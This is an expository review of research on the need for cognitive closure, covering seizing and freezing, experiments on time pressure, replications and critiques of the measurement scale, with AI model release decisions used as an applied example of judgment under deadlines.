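# Need for Cognitive Closure and Premature Judgment Under Deadlines

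## What the need for cognitive closure is and why deadlines raise it

In social psychology, the need for cognitive closure is the desire for a firm answer to a question, "any firm answer as compared to ..." (Kruglanski, 2004, *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*). For example, a traveller checking a departures board needs to know her gate and doesn't care which gate it is. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, of the University of Maryland, developed the concept with colleagues from the 1980s onward.

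People differ in how strongly they desire cognitive closure, and the same person desires it more in some situations than in others. Kruglanski and his colleagues hold that deadlines strengthen this desire. On their account, someone short of time accepts the answer suggested by the first usable information, stops looking, and gives too little weight to later information.

This matters whenever a serious judgment has a deadline. One example is the release verdict, an AI developer's decision, after safety testing, that it may deploy a model. If the launch date is close and test results are still coming in, the theory gives reason to worry that the developer will conclude the model is safe from an early impression, before testing is done.

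### From lay epistemics to the 1996 paper

Kruglanski's work on closure grew out of a more general question about how ordinary people come to believe that they know something. He called his answer the theory of lay epistemics ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), and in *The Lay Epistemic Framework* (1989) he meant it to cover beliefs about science, religion and politics alike. Its main claim is that laypeople and scientists form knowledge in basically the same way. They think of a possible answer, look for evidence, and keep the answer or drop it. People who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) gives the example of Charles, a graduate of a theological seminary. Someone who hears this about him will conclude that he is a priest only if she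 already believes that every seminary graduate is one.

This procedure has no built-in stopping point. People could always consider another hypothesis or look up another fact, but they stop because their time is finite and they have to act. In lay epistemics, when they stop depends heavily on motivation, mainly the need for closure. Kruglanski regards closing one's mind as necessary as well as hazardous, because a person who could never do it would never finish a judgment. His book focuses on the harm, but a judgment reached early can still be correct.

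Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, traces the groundwork for the concept to a 1980 publication. Kruglanski himself dates the research on closure to a 1983 paper with Tali Freund, who worked with him at Tel Aviv University. He published a definition under the name "need for closure" in 1990, and in 1994 he and Donna Webster published a questionnaire that measures how much people differ in it. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, gave the theory the form that later researchers use. They treated the need as both a lasting trait and a state that situations can cause, and they derived its effects from two tendencies: urgency, the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, and permanence, the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. In the paper's subtitle, they called what people do under these tendencies "seizing" and "freezing".

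### What raises the need and what lowers it

In this theory, people fall along a continuum from badly wanting an answer to wanting to avoid one. Those who avoid answers like to keep their options open or enjoy the uncertainty, and a definite conclusion feels to them like a loss. Strojny and colleagues complain that researchers have neglected this end of the continuum, and that some mistake a low need for closure for a lack of any motivation. Cultures also differ in this respect. Kruglanski cites the sociologist Donald Levine on traditional Java, where etiquette treats plain speaking as rude and people deal with one another in long, indirect ways.

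A person's need for closure at a given moment depends on the benefits and drawbacks she perceives. It rises with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one, and falls with the benefits of staying open and the drawbacks of being committed.

Suppose Anna has until six this evening to tell a letting agent whether she wants a flat. She loses nothing by being undecided at ten in the morning, but if she is still undecided at half past five, she may lose the flat. Deciding lets her act in time, and that benefit grows as the deadline approaches. This is the main reason Kruglanski gives for expecting deadlines to raise the need for closure.

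His other reason is that thinking takes effort. An answer lets a person stop thinking, and that relief matters more when thinking is hard or unpleasant. He therefore expects background noise, fatigue, alcohol and tedious tasks to raise the need for closure. He also expects people to want closure more when those whose esteem they value admire decisiveness, and when the situation requires them to make a judgment.

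Kruglanski makes the bold claim that a rattling printer, a dull form and a closing date, which seem to have little in common, all work through the same desire for closure. Researchers have relied on this claim when using noise or fatigue to raise the need for closure in the laboratory. Their results apply to deadlines only to the extent that the claim is true.

It isn't clear which of the two reasons applies to a deadline. According to the 2004 book, a deadline makes an answer more valuable. But on a University of Maryland page about his research, Kruglanski lists time pressure with fatigue, noise and intoxication as things that make information hard to process. At half past five, Anna could both want an answer more and be less able to think. Some recent researchers treat the link between time pressure and the need for closure as settled. One experiment in *Why do some people refuse to compromise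 their positions* (2025) used time pressure on the assumption that it "reliably heightens" this need. Critics have disputed whether the need for closure is a distinct motive, and whether time pressure changes what people want or only what they can do.

Several things lower the need for closure. The most important is fear of invalidity, the worry that a mistaken judgment will have serious consequences. If Anna had to sign for two years, she would have a reason to hold off and ask more questions. Accountability has a similar effect, since people who expect to answer to others for a decision tend to consider more before making it. People also put off closure when they enjoy the inquiry itself, as with Kruglanski's example of the statistical consultant who turns a simple question into a long analysis. They do the same when any answer would cause trouble, as when two friends quarrel and each wants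 to hear that the other is wrong.

Fear of being wrong can also make people settle on an answer sooner, however. Suppose Anna's sister is a surveyor whom Anna trusts completely. If the sister says the flat is sound, then the more Anna worries about making a mistake, the more readily she may accept that answer and stop looking. Kruglanski calls such a trusted source an "epistemic authority", and he accepts that concern for validity can speed closure once that source has given an answer.

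He also assumes that all this happens outside people's awareness. Someone who cut her search short and someone who dragged it out may both feel that they considered about the right amount of information. If so, people's reports that they were thorough are poor evidence that they were.

### Seizing, crystallization and freezing

Anna begins the day with no opinion of the flat. She wants to know whether it is good, and would be just as content to learn that it isn't. She sees it at ten and finds that the rooms are light and the street is quiet.

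*Seizing* is settling quickly on an answer that the first usable information suggests. A person in this phase is not closed-minded in the ordinary sense, because she is eager for anything that could settle the question. Kruglanski points out that nobody can reach a conclusion without some evidence that seems to support it, and this is why people under a strong need for closure seek evidence so eagerly. But they tend not to look for rival explanations. With a week to decide, Anna might wonder whether the street is quiet only on weekday mornings, or why the last tenant left. With eight hours, she is less likely to. This can even leave her more confident, because she hasn't thought of reasons to doubt her answer.

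At some point, perhaps over lunch, Anna goes from thinking "it's probably fine" to thinking "it's a good flat". This is *crystallization*, which Kruglanski and Webster described as the change from a "hesitant conjecture" to something the person takes as fact. It can happen without any announcement or signature. Anna has told no one, and the agent is still waiting for her answer.

From then on, the same motive has the opposite effect. *Freezing* is holding on to an answer once reached and giving later evidence too little weight. At three o'clock a former tenant tells Anna that the bedroom grows mould every winter. Had she heard this at ten, before she saw the light rooms, she might have built her whole judgment around it. At three she assumes the tenant never opened the windows. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, in which earlier information has more influence, so the same facts in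 a different order would have led to a different judgment. Experimenters find it a useful sign of freezing because they can change the order of the facts without changing the facts.

Kruglanski reasons that a deadline should cause freezing as well as seizing because, if lacking an answer is unpleasant, people will want to find one quickly and avoid losing it. For Anna at three o'clock, taking the mould seriously would mean having no answer again, with three hours left instead of eight. After six, she no longer has this reason to avoid reconsidering. If she still dismisses talk of mould the following week, when she has no deadline, something else must be sustaining her belief.

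### Easier to persuade, then harder

The theory implies that people with a strong need for closure should be easier to persuade than other people before crystallization, because they lack an answer and someone else's argument can provide one. After crystallization they should be harder to persuade, because accepting the argument could mean giving up the answer they already have.

Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested this in 1993, in a pair of studies that Kruglanski describes in the book. Each participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, then discussed the verdict with a partner who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters and always took the opposite side. Half the participants had also received a legal analysis that pointed clearly to one party, so they began the discussion with a fairly firm opinion. The rest had only a hunch. To raise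 the need for closure, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer in the room for some participants but not others.

The noise made people with only a hunch move further towards their partner's verdict and spend less time arguing, but it made those who had read the legal analysis more resistant. In the second study, the experimenters compared people who scored high and low on the questionnaire instead of using printer noise, and they found the same reversal. This is good evidence for the theory, because if noise merely made people tired of arguing, both groups should have given in sooner. Neither study involved a deadline, though, so applying the results to deadlines assumes that deadlines and noise both work by raising the desire for closure.

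In a 2002 study, Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx looked for the turning point by having people choose repeatedly among brands of detergent or margarine in a simulated shop. They judged that a shopper's belief had crystallized when she began to use one rule, such as choosing by price, that she then kept to until the end. Shoppers with a high need for closure looked up more product information before that point than after it. Shoppers with a low need showed no such difference, and fewer of them ever settled on a rule.

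A strong need for closure can also lead to a longer search. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) collects cases of this. In one series of studies, Sankaran and colleagues gave participants 25 reasoning problems and, once they had done six, let them press a button to declare their goal achieved and stop. People with a higher need for closure put in less effort and scored worse. When the experimenters removed the button, people with a higher need worked harder and did better. Kossowska and colleagues conclude that such people want certainty and will use whatever means seems most likely to provide it. They take a shortcut if there is one they trust. If there isn't, or if something has shaken their confidence in what they already believe, they search more thoroughly.

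This is plausible, but it lets the theory explain opposite results. Mayseless and Kruglanski found in 1987 that people led to want closure asked for fewer repeat looks at a briefly shown digit than people led to avoid it. Roets and Van Hiel found in 2008 that people high in the need for closure asked for more repeat looks at obscured digits than people low in it. A theory that fits both findings is hard to refute unless the researcher says beforehand whether the participants have an easy answer available. The jury studies met that condition because the experimenters decided who would get the legal analysis. Someone who explains a real decision afterward usually can't meet it, because she has to infer the moment of crystallization from the behaviour she wants to explain.

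For someone in Anna's position, then, it matters a great deal who reaches her first. Kruglanski remarks that people with a high need for closure may be obedient followers on new questions but very obstinate opponents on old ones.

### Wanting an answer and wanting this answer

Everything so far concerns *nonspecific closure*, the wish for any firm answer. *Specific closure* is the wish for one particular answer. Kruglanski illustrates the difference with a student's score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. An admissions officer wants to know the score so she can make her decision, and a low score is as useful to her as a high one. The student's mother wants to hear that the score is high.

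The two wishes bias judgment differently. The officer has no preferred answer, so if she closes too early, her error will go whichever way the first information pointed. The mother's errors will lean towards good news, because she will hold on to it but quickly reopen the question if the news is bad. Kruglanski cites evidence from Ditto and Lopez (1992) that people cut their inquiry short when early information supports the conclusion they prefer, and prolong it when it doesn't.

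He puts the two wishes on separate scales, but one could plausibly grow into the other. Anna started the day like the admissions officer. By mid-afternoon she has decided where the desk will go and told her parents about the light. Giving up the flat would now mean disappointment and some embarrassment, as well as continued uncertainty. Her wish for an answer has become a wish for *yes*, which will outlast the six o'clock deadline. It may be why she still disregards the mould a week later.

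Wanting any answer and wanting a particular one look similar from outside, since both can lead a person to ignore a warning she should have heeded. When Anna only wanted an answer, hearing about the mould first or having until Friday to decide could have changed her mind. Once she wanted the flat, extra days might only have given her more time to find reasons to take it.

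## Laboratory experiments on individual judgment

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give two groups the same facts in opposite orders, hurry half of each group, and compare their judgments. Anna's case doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun her day so that she hears about the mould first. Most of the direct evidence that time pressure makes individuals seize and freeze comes from experiments that Kruglanski and a few colleagues ran in the 1980s and 1990s.

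### The three experiments of 1983

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, reported three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers. The experiments covered primacy effects, ethnic stereotyping and numerical anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from. Kruglanski and Freund suspected that all three happen because a person settles on an answer and becomes less aware of alternatives and of facts that don't fit. If so, time pressure should strengthen all three effects, and fear of being wrong should weaken them. To test this, they hurried only some participants and led only some to worry about how someone would evaluate their judgments.

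In the primacy experiment, participants formed an impression of a person from favourable and unfavourable information. Suppose unhurried participants give an average rating of 6 out of 10 when they get the good news first and 5 when they get the bad news first, a primacy effect of 1 point. To show that time pressure increases the effect, the experimenters need a wider gap among hurried participants, say 2 points. This is a difference between two differences, which takes far more participants to measure well than a simple difference. Kruglanski reports that the primacy effect grew with time pressure and shrank when participants expected to be held accountable for their judgments.

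For their anchoring experiment, Kruglanski and Freund borrowed a task with correct answers from the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who asked people which of two events was more likely. Some events were simple, such as drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, which has a 50% chance. Others were conjunctive, meaning that several things all have to happen. An example is drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back after each draw. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Others were disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws, again putting the marble back each time, is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

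Seven reds in a row is therefore slightly less likely than the simple draw, and at least one red in seven is slightly more likely. People tend to get both comparisons wrong. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that they start from the chance of a single draw and adjust it too little. They end up too close to 90% for seven reds, which they overestimate, and too close to 10% for at least one red, which they underestimate.

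In Kruglanski's terms, people can seize on the first number as an early answer, and freezing on it cuts their adjustment short. Both errors were larger among hurried participants and smaller among those who expected to answer for their judgments. Since one error is an overestimate and the other an underestimate, hurry can't simply have raised or lowered all the estimates. The result doesn't show whether hurried participants wanted to stop or just had no time to multiply.

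In the stereotyping experiment, the early answer was a belief participants already held. Each participant graded a composition attributed to either an Ashkenazi or a Sephardi Jew. (In Israel, these terms roughly separate families with roots in Europe from those with roots in North Africa and the Middle East.) The author's supposed origin affected the grades more when participants were in a hurry and less when they feared evaluation.

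Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to matter more to people who feared evaluation than to people who didn't. This is plausible because people with nothing at stake may settle on their first answer anyway, so hurrying them changes little, while people who would otherwise have been careful can become much less so. On this reasoning, a deadline does the most damage when people have good reason to take their time.

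### Changing the method

Any single method of rushing people or making them worry might have side effects that produce the result. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985) therefore ran three more primacy experiments with different combinations of methods, reported in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*.

| Experiments | What raised the desire for an answer | What raised the fear of being wrong |
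|---|---|---|
| 1983, all three | Time pressure | Expecting an evaluation |
| 1985, first | Having to give one overall judgment | Harm that a mistake could do to the person under discussion |
| 1985, second | Time pressure | Harm that a mistake could do to the person under discussion |
| 1985, third | Having to give one overall judgment | Expecting an evaluation |

In all three experiments, the primacy effect was larger when the desire for an answer was high and smaller when the fear of being wrong was high. Only the second experiment used time pressure. The other two compared people who made a single overall judgment of someone with people who judged several qualities separately. The single judgments depended more on the information that came first. A release verdict is also a single judgment, although the testers who contribute to it may report on many separate risks.

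The first two experiments of 1985 also improved on the earlier ones because someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake. In 1983, participants had mainly their own embarrassment to fear. Concern for another person also reduced the effect of order, at least when the experimenters had just pointed out the harm.

In 1991, Heaton and Kruglanski returned to time pressure, asking 58 people to predict how well a job candidate would do. Those under high time pressure relied more on the information they received first. Introverts did so more than extraverts, but only under high time pressure. Each combination of time pressure and personality type had only about 15 people, so the finding about introverts is tentative.

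Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, used fatigue instead of time pressure. Psychology students played a personnel manager assessing a job applicant. Some did the task before or after an ordinary class, and others straight after a long final examination. Those who had just taken the exam showed a larger primacy effect. When the experimenters made students accountable for their impressions, the difference between tired and fresh students disappeared.

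Telling students that they would have to account for their impressions shouldn't have helped if the exam had simply left them unable to take in the later information. It did help, which suggests that they had been able to make more effort but unwilling to. But people can sometimes compensate for a real loss of capacity by trying harder, and Webster and colleagues discuss depleted capacity as an alternative explanation. Students who have just finished an exam may also be keen to leave, which would also increase their desire for an answer, but not for the reason the experimenters had in mind.

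### When the first explanation changes

Experiments that Donna Webster published in 1993, which Kruglanski describes at length, count against the objection that need for closure is just a grand name for hurried or bored people falling back on crude judgments. Participants heard a woman give a speech against student exchange programmes and then judged what she really thought. Some learned that she had chosen her position freely and others that she had had little choice. People in such studies usually give too little weight to the lack of choice and assume that speakers mean what they say, an error psychologists call the correspondence bias.

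Webster raised the need for closure in some participants by making the task seem dull compared with what came next. These participants expected to watch a comedy video afterward, while others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics. Those expecting the comedy showed more of the bias than those expecting the lecture.

In a further experiment, Webster changed which explanation came to mind first by telling participants that the study was about how subtle pressure from an experimenter can affect what people write. The participants with the dull task were now the most inclined to attribute an essay to pressure, even when the writer's earlier survey answers showed that she agreed with it. People under a high need for closure thus took up whichever explanation the experimenter had made prominent. If their thinking had simply become cruder, they should have made the usual error again.

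Chiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1999 using time pressure. Their participants in Hong Kong and the United States read about escaped cattle that hit a farmer. In one version a single bull had broken away, and in the other the whole herd had. Without much time pressure, the two groups explained the event in much the same way. Under high time pressure, the Chinese participants put more weight on the nature of the herd, and the Americans put more on the nature of the individual bull. Earlier work had found that each group favored the kind of explanation more familiar in its culture. So people under time pressure may seize on an assumption they held before any evidence arrived. A team that already believes its models are safe could settle on that answer early, without a single test result.

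### Persuasion before and after forming an opinion

In Kruglanski, Webster and Klem's 1993 studies, printer noise made mock jurors more resistant to persuasion only if they already had a basis for an opinion.

The same researchers also examined whose verdict prevails when people differ in their need for closure. They formed two-person juries in which one member scored high on the questionnaire. In 17 of the 22 juries, the pair settled on the verdict that this member had held earlier. If each member had been equally likely to prevail, the high scorer would have prevailed in 17 or more juries less than 1% of the time. With only 22 juries, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 92%.

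The jury result fits the idea of freezing, since the person who most dislikes losing an answer is the least likely to give it up. The result could also reflect a forceful manner that tends to go with high scores. The experimenters didn't choose who scored high, so they can't rule out other differences between the two members as the explanation.

These studies didn't involve a deadline. One relied on a trait participants already had, and the other on a noisy printer. A trait can't show what happens when the situation changes. The most important finding for a release decision would be that a deadline makes people with an opinion resist contrary evidence and makes people without one easier to convince. These studies make that a reasonable prediction, but Kruglanski, Webster and Klem didn't test it.

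### How much people look for, and what they look for

The primacy experiments concern how people weigh information they are given, but outside the laboratory people also decide how much to look for. In the hiring task, Webster and colleagues gave students a list of the documents available about the applicant, such as a résumé, references and transcripts, and the number of pages in each. Tired students asked for fewer pages before making up their minds, and accountable students asked for more.

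In a 1987 experiment, Mayseless and Kruglanski showed participants enlarged photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, taken from odd angles. Participants listed everything each object might be and then chose one possibility. To make some participants want closure, the experimenters told them that intelligent people tend to have clear-cut opinions. They told others that intelligence is linked to correct visual recognition, which gave them a reason to avoid committing too soon. The participants who wanted closure listed the fewest possibilities, those who wanted to avoid it listed the most, and a group without special instructions came in between.

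Thinking of fewer possibilities also affects which facts people look for. In a 1988 study, Kruglanski and Mayseless asked people to find out whether someone was an architect. Those high in the need for closure tended to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity and an interest in how things look, which painters also have. People who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that could distinguish architects from painters, such as ones about mathematical ability. A safety team could make the same mistake by running many tests that both safe and dangerous models would pass.

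Narrow searches for information can leave people feeling confident. Kruglanski reports higher confidence in experiments that raised the need for closure through time pressure, noise, dull tasks and instructions praising clear opinions. If narrow searches are the reason, as he argues, managers can infer very little from a hurried team's confidence about how much the team has checked.

People high in the need for closure may also accept a new fact without working out what else it changes. In a 1998 study by Houghton and Kardes, participants estimated the market shares of several competing firms and then learned that one firm had changed its strategy. Market shares add up to 100%, so if one firm gains five points, the others must lose five in total. Participants high in the need for closure were worse at adjusting the other firms' shares to match. Houghton and Kardes measured the trait and applied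 no time pressure, but someone updating a long assessment shortly before it is due could easily make the same mistake.

In *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, Kemmelmeier (2015) proposed that people who want closure may give extra thought to information that contradicts their expectations, in order to reconcile it with what they believe. This experimental work challenged the common assumption that they resist or ignore such information.

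In *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better*, Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016) asked 67 high school students to imagine meeting someone who seemed dishonest, and to rate how useful various questions would be for finding out whether he really was. Some questions fitted the first impression, such as whether he had cheated in an exam, and others went against it, such as whether he had returned money he found in the street. In half the conditions, students also had to keep a string of eight characters in mind throughout.

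Among students who did not have to hold characters in memory, those with a higher need for closure showed a stronger preference for questions that went against the first impression. Among students who did, the pattern reversed. Strojny and colleagues think this is because people react differently to questions than to facts. The statement that a seemingly dishonest man returned the money threatens the first impression, so people are tempted to dismiss it. The question whether he returned it leaves something uncertain, and someone who dislikes uncertainty will want to resolve it. She may also expect the answer to confirm what she thinks. But a surprising answer takes mental effort to deal with, so people short of mental capacity stick to safer questions.

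I would not lean on this too heavily if I were a manager, one might say, because the students only rated questions.

The participants never received an answer, so the study can't show what they would have done with an unwelcome one. It does suggest that people with a strong desire for closure can still ask hard questions if they have attention to spare, which a deadline may take away.

In *The effects of cognitive closure need and time pressure on individual risk*, Zhang, Chen and Wang (2025) had 91 college students play a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns more but may burst it and lose the player's accumulated earnings. Students with a low need for closure took fewer risks under time pressure than without it, while time pressure made no significant difference for students with a high need.

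This could mean that time pressure makes people with a low need for closure behave more like people with a high need. It could also be that hurried players had less time to pump. Either way, the students gathered no evidence and had no early conclusion to defend, so we can learn little about seizing or freezing from the game. It is mainly useful here as a warning that a deadline may affect some people differently from others, and that those who are usually relaxed about uncertainty aren't necessarily immune.

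Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Time pressure strengthens this effect. In a preregistered replication, they traced the increase to changes in what people looked at early on. Hurried people may therefore judge differently because they adapt their search to the time available, even if they don't dislike uncertainty.

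In all these searches, participants had no preferred answer. In 1992, Ditto and Lopez gave people a reason to prefer one by telling some of them that they lacked a fictitious enzyme. They took longer than the others to decide that their test was complete. In a 1998 follow-up by Ditto and colleagues, everyone tested positive for the enzyme, but some learned that it protected against disease and others that it caused disease. The experimenters then mentioned that blood sugar could produce a false reading. People with bad news considered how likely this was when they judged the test's accuracy, while people with good news considered the test equally accurate whether a false reading was likely or not.

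Kruglanski predicts from such results that bad news should get a careful hearing when it comes first, as should good news that comes after it, but that bad news that follows good news should get much less attention. He knew of no experiment on this when he wrote the book. One would be worth running, because a developer hoping to launch is in much the same position as someone waiting for a good test result.

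### Attempts to repeat the results

The experiments of 1983, 1985 and 1991 all came from Kruglanski and his collaborators, so independent replication matters. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public atlas of replications, which its page *Has this study been replicated?* says covers more than 4,400 findings. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page lists 58 studies but not the 1983 or 1996 papers, which appeared in that journal. The 1985 and 1991 papers are also absent from the 24 studies on its *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* page. FORRT warns that the atlas is incomplete, but there seems to be no preregistered replication of any of these experiments, and no meta-analysis that pools the evidence on time pressure and primacy.

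Researchers have retested the primacy effect without time pressure. The effect dates to 1946, when Solomon Asch reported that the order of adjectives in a description changed people's impressions. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* page lists three replications of Asch's paper, two with mixed results and one that failed. The failure is less relevant here because it concerned whether warmth matters more than other traits, a different sense of "primacy".

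Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 people. Participants heard a list of adjectives with the most positive one either first or last, as in "fun, witty, and vicious" and the same words reversed. Sullivan found a small primacy effect. To test whether it occurs because listeners assume that a speaker puts the most important thing first, she told some participants that a computer had shuffled the list. She found no evidence for this explanation.

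The primacy effect can disappear when people judge richer material. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports preregistered analyses of judgments that 1,395 people made from videos of 200 others in ten situations each. Judgments from the later situations were more closely related to the overall impression than judgments from the earlier ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

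Neither result contradicts Kruglanski, who expects strong primacy effects only when the need for closure is high. But they undermine the everyday belief that first impressions usually have the most influence. If unhurried people given plenty of evidence lean towards what they saw last, time pressure has to reverse that tendency, not just exaggerate it, to produce a primacy effect.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the anchoring result more stringently in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and did not find in any of them that less time brought estimates closer to an anchor. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was either double or about half the true length. The anchors had a very large effect, producing estimates about 1,570 km apart on average, but people with a two-minute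 limit were not significantly more affected than people with no limit.

In that study, people with a time limit worked about twice as fast as the others but reported feeling no more hurried. Kruglanski's theory is about pressure that people feel, so the study didn't really test it. Two of the other studies used unusual formats in which anchoring was inconsistent or absent, so there was little anchoring for time pressure to increase. The fourth is more informative because it used standard questions with a time limit on each, and anchoring appeared but the time limit made no difference to it.

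Röseler and colleagues supplied the anchors themselves, so their work was not a repeat of the 1983 anchoring experiment. That experiment used Bar-Hillel's task, in which the starting number is part of the problem and calculating the answer takes time. Röseler and colleagues' results still make it unwise to treat the earlier experiment as settled evidence that time pressure makes people stick to their first number.

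### Students, small samples and short sessions

Most participants in these experiments were students. When an experimenter decides at random whom to hurry, the hurried and unhurried groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference between them is evidence that hurrying people can change their judgment, even if they are all students. Such a difference doesn't show how large the change would be among specialists who know the subject, have procedures to follow and will live with the outcome.

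The small samples are a more serious problem. The three experiments of 1983 averaged about 115 participants each. If the primacy experiment had that many, spread evenly over the two orders and the two levels of time pressure, the standard error of the difference between the two primacy effects would be 4/√115, or about 0.37 standard deviations of the ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or a little over one standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of time pressure, and if it did detect one, it would probably overestimate it.

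It is a little surprising that six experiments in a row, three in 1983 and three in 1985, came out as predicted. If each had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time, and if each had a 50% chance, less than 2% of the time. The effects may have been very large. But researchers at the time rarely announced their plans in advance and often left disappointing experiments unpublished, so the direction of the results deserves more trust than their size.

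Short sessions limit what the experiments can show about freezing. A participant in a primacy experiment gets all the information in one sitting and makes a judgment soon afterward. If early information influences her judgment more than later information, the theory's explanation is freezing, in which she forms a belief and then discounts what comes later. But she may instead have paid less attention towards the end, and an experimenter who sees only the final rating can't easily tell which happened.

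Deadlines in these studies also ended with the session. Anna was still dismissing the mould a week after her deadline passed. To find out whether hurried participants do the same, the experimenters would have had to bring them back, give them time, and show them the evidence again.

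## Whether deadlines change motivation or only mental capacity

Kruglanski holds that hurried people rely more on early information because they want an answer. Reduced mental capacity could also explain this. Someone with ten minutes instead of an hour reads less, forgets more and has little attention left for working out how the facts fit together, so she would make many of the same mistakes even if she were content to stay undecided.

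Cognitive capacity is the attention and working memory a person can give to a task, and motivation is how much they want to use them. If a launch date mainly uses up testers' capacity, an AI developer can help by hiring more testers or giving them less to do. If it makes them want the question settled, new testers will want that too, and making everyone answerable for mistakes may help more.

Researchers can separate the effects of motivation and mental capacity by studying people who want closure even when nobody is hurrying them. These people have as much time and quiet as anyone else, so if they make the same mistakes as hurried people, a lack of time or quiet can't be the reason. This only works if researchers can measure the desire for closure without also measuring ability.

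### The questionnaire and its critics

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced the Need for Closure Scale, 42 statements that people rate by how much they agree. The statements cover five facets of the trait: liking order, wanting to know what to expect, decisiveness, unease with ambiguity, and unwillingness to consider other views. Webster and Kruglanski compared accounting students with art students, assuming the groups would differ in the trait, and found that their scores did differ. High scorers also showed some of the same effects as people in experiments that raised the need for closure. Webster and Kruglanski concluded that the scale was reliable and valid.

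As Roets recounts, Neuberg, Judice and West objected in *What the Need for Closure Scale Measures and What It Does Not* (1997) that answers to the 42 items were only loosely related, and that the five facets related differently to other traits. If all the facets express one desire, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Decisiveness was the exception, because decisive people didn't score higher on the rest. A single total could therefore give the same score to two people with little in common.

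Neuberg and his colleagues proposed splitting the scale into decisiveness and a preference for structure. They suggested that decisiveness might reflect seizing and the preference for structure freezing. Kruglanski and four colleagues replied the same year, calling the critique "psychometric nay-saying" and arguing that nothing supported this way of dividing seizing from freezing.

Later evidence partly supported both sides. In samples from the United States, Europe and South Korea, one-factor and two-factor models fitted about equally well, but decisiveness repeatedly correlated negatively with the other facets, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale. But when Roets, Van Hiel and Cornelis built separate tasks for seizing and freezing in 2006, decisiveness and the preference for structure each predicted seizing and freezing about equally well.

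A simpler explanation was the wording of the decisiveness items. One asks whether people "usually see the one best solution very quickly", which describes an ability. People can decide quickly because they are good at it, and wanting an answer badly doesn't make someone good at finding one. Mannetti and colleagues, including Kruglanski, made this point in 2002.

Roets and Van Hiel tested this in *Separating Ability From Need* (2007). They wrote six new items about *wanting* to decide quickly, then gave 164 students three tasks in which nobody could be sure of the answer, so finishing quickly meant settling for a guess. The students estimated probabilities that were too hard to work out in their heads, identified digits that appeared for 30 milliseconds, and answered analogy questions, some of which had no correct option.

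The students also rated their own ability to reach clear answers. The old decisiveness items correlated .56 with this self-rated ability, and the new items only .11. After Roets and Van Hiel controlled for self-rated ability, the old items explained about another 1% of the variation in how readily students settled, which could easily be chance, while the new items explained about another 5%. That share is modest, but it is evidence that wanting an answer affects how soon people stop, beyond the effect of how good they think they are at finding one.

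In another of their experiments, 39 students rated how much they liked a person described by a single trait while keeping four or eight letters in memory. On some trials the experimenters said that the rating mattered most, and on others that the memory task did. Students took 5.1 seconds over the rating when it mattered most and 3.7 seconds when it delayed the more important memory task. High scorers on the new items were faster than low scorers when the rating mattered most, but when the memory task mattered most, everyone hurried and the difference disappeared.

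The longer string of letters made students slower (4.9 seconds versus 3.9). In this case, having less attention to spare and wanting to be done had opposite effects on speed. If a deadline only used up attention, as a memory task does, it's not obvious why it would make people decide faster.

With the new items replacing the old ones, the scale fitted a single dimension, as Webster and Kruglanski had intended. Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, note that Kruglanski's own group has since called the 41-item revision "improved". They also report that 93 people who took it twice, a month apart, had very consistent scores (r = .87).

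Earlier studies had found no link between decisiveness and conservative beliefs or racism. Roets and Van Hiel (2006), in *Need for Closure Relations with Authoritarianism, Conservative Beliefs and Racism*, used the revised items in two samples of Flemish students and found a link with both. Older studies that found no effect of decisiveness may therefore have been measuring the wrong thing.

Researchers still disagree about how many things the questionnaires measure. In 2005 Pierro and Kruglanski produced a 14-item version, half measuring urgency and half permanence. Silva-Alegria (2025), in *Psychometric Properties Of The Need For Cognitive Closure Scale*, gave it to 328 people in Peru and found that neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fit the data. After he cut it to eight items, a two-factor model fit acceptably, but the correlation between urgency and permanence was only .15.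 An earlier study in Spain that used all 14 items found a correlation of .67.

A correlation of .15 is lower than we would expect if, as the theory holds, one desire drives both seizing and freezing. But several of the remaining urgency items describe what people do, such as deciding without hesitation, rather than what they want, so they may have the same flaw as the old decisiveness items.

### Effort and accuracy under time pressure

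Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, tried to measure motivation and capacity in one experiment. They borrowed a framework from research on effort, in which people work harder as a task gets harder, up to the most effort they are willing to make, and give up if the task seems impossible. On this view, a strong need for closure should lower the limit on the effort people will put into gathering information.

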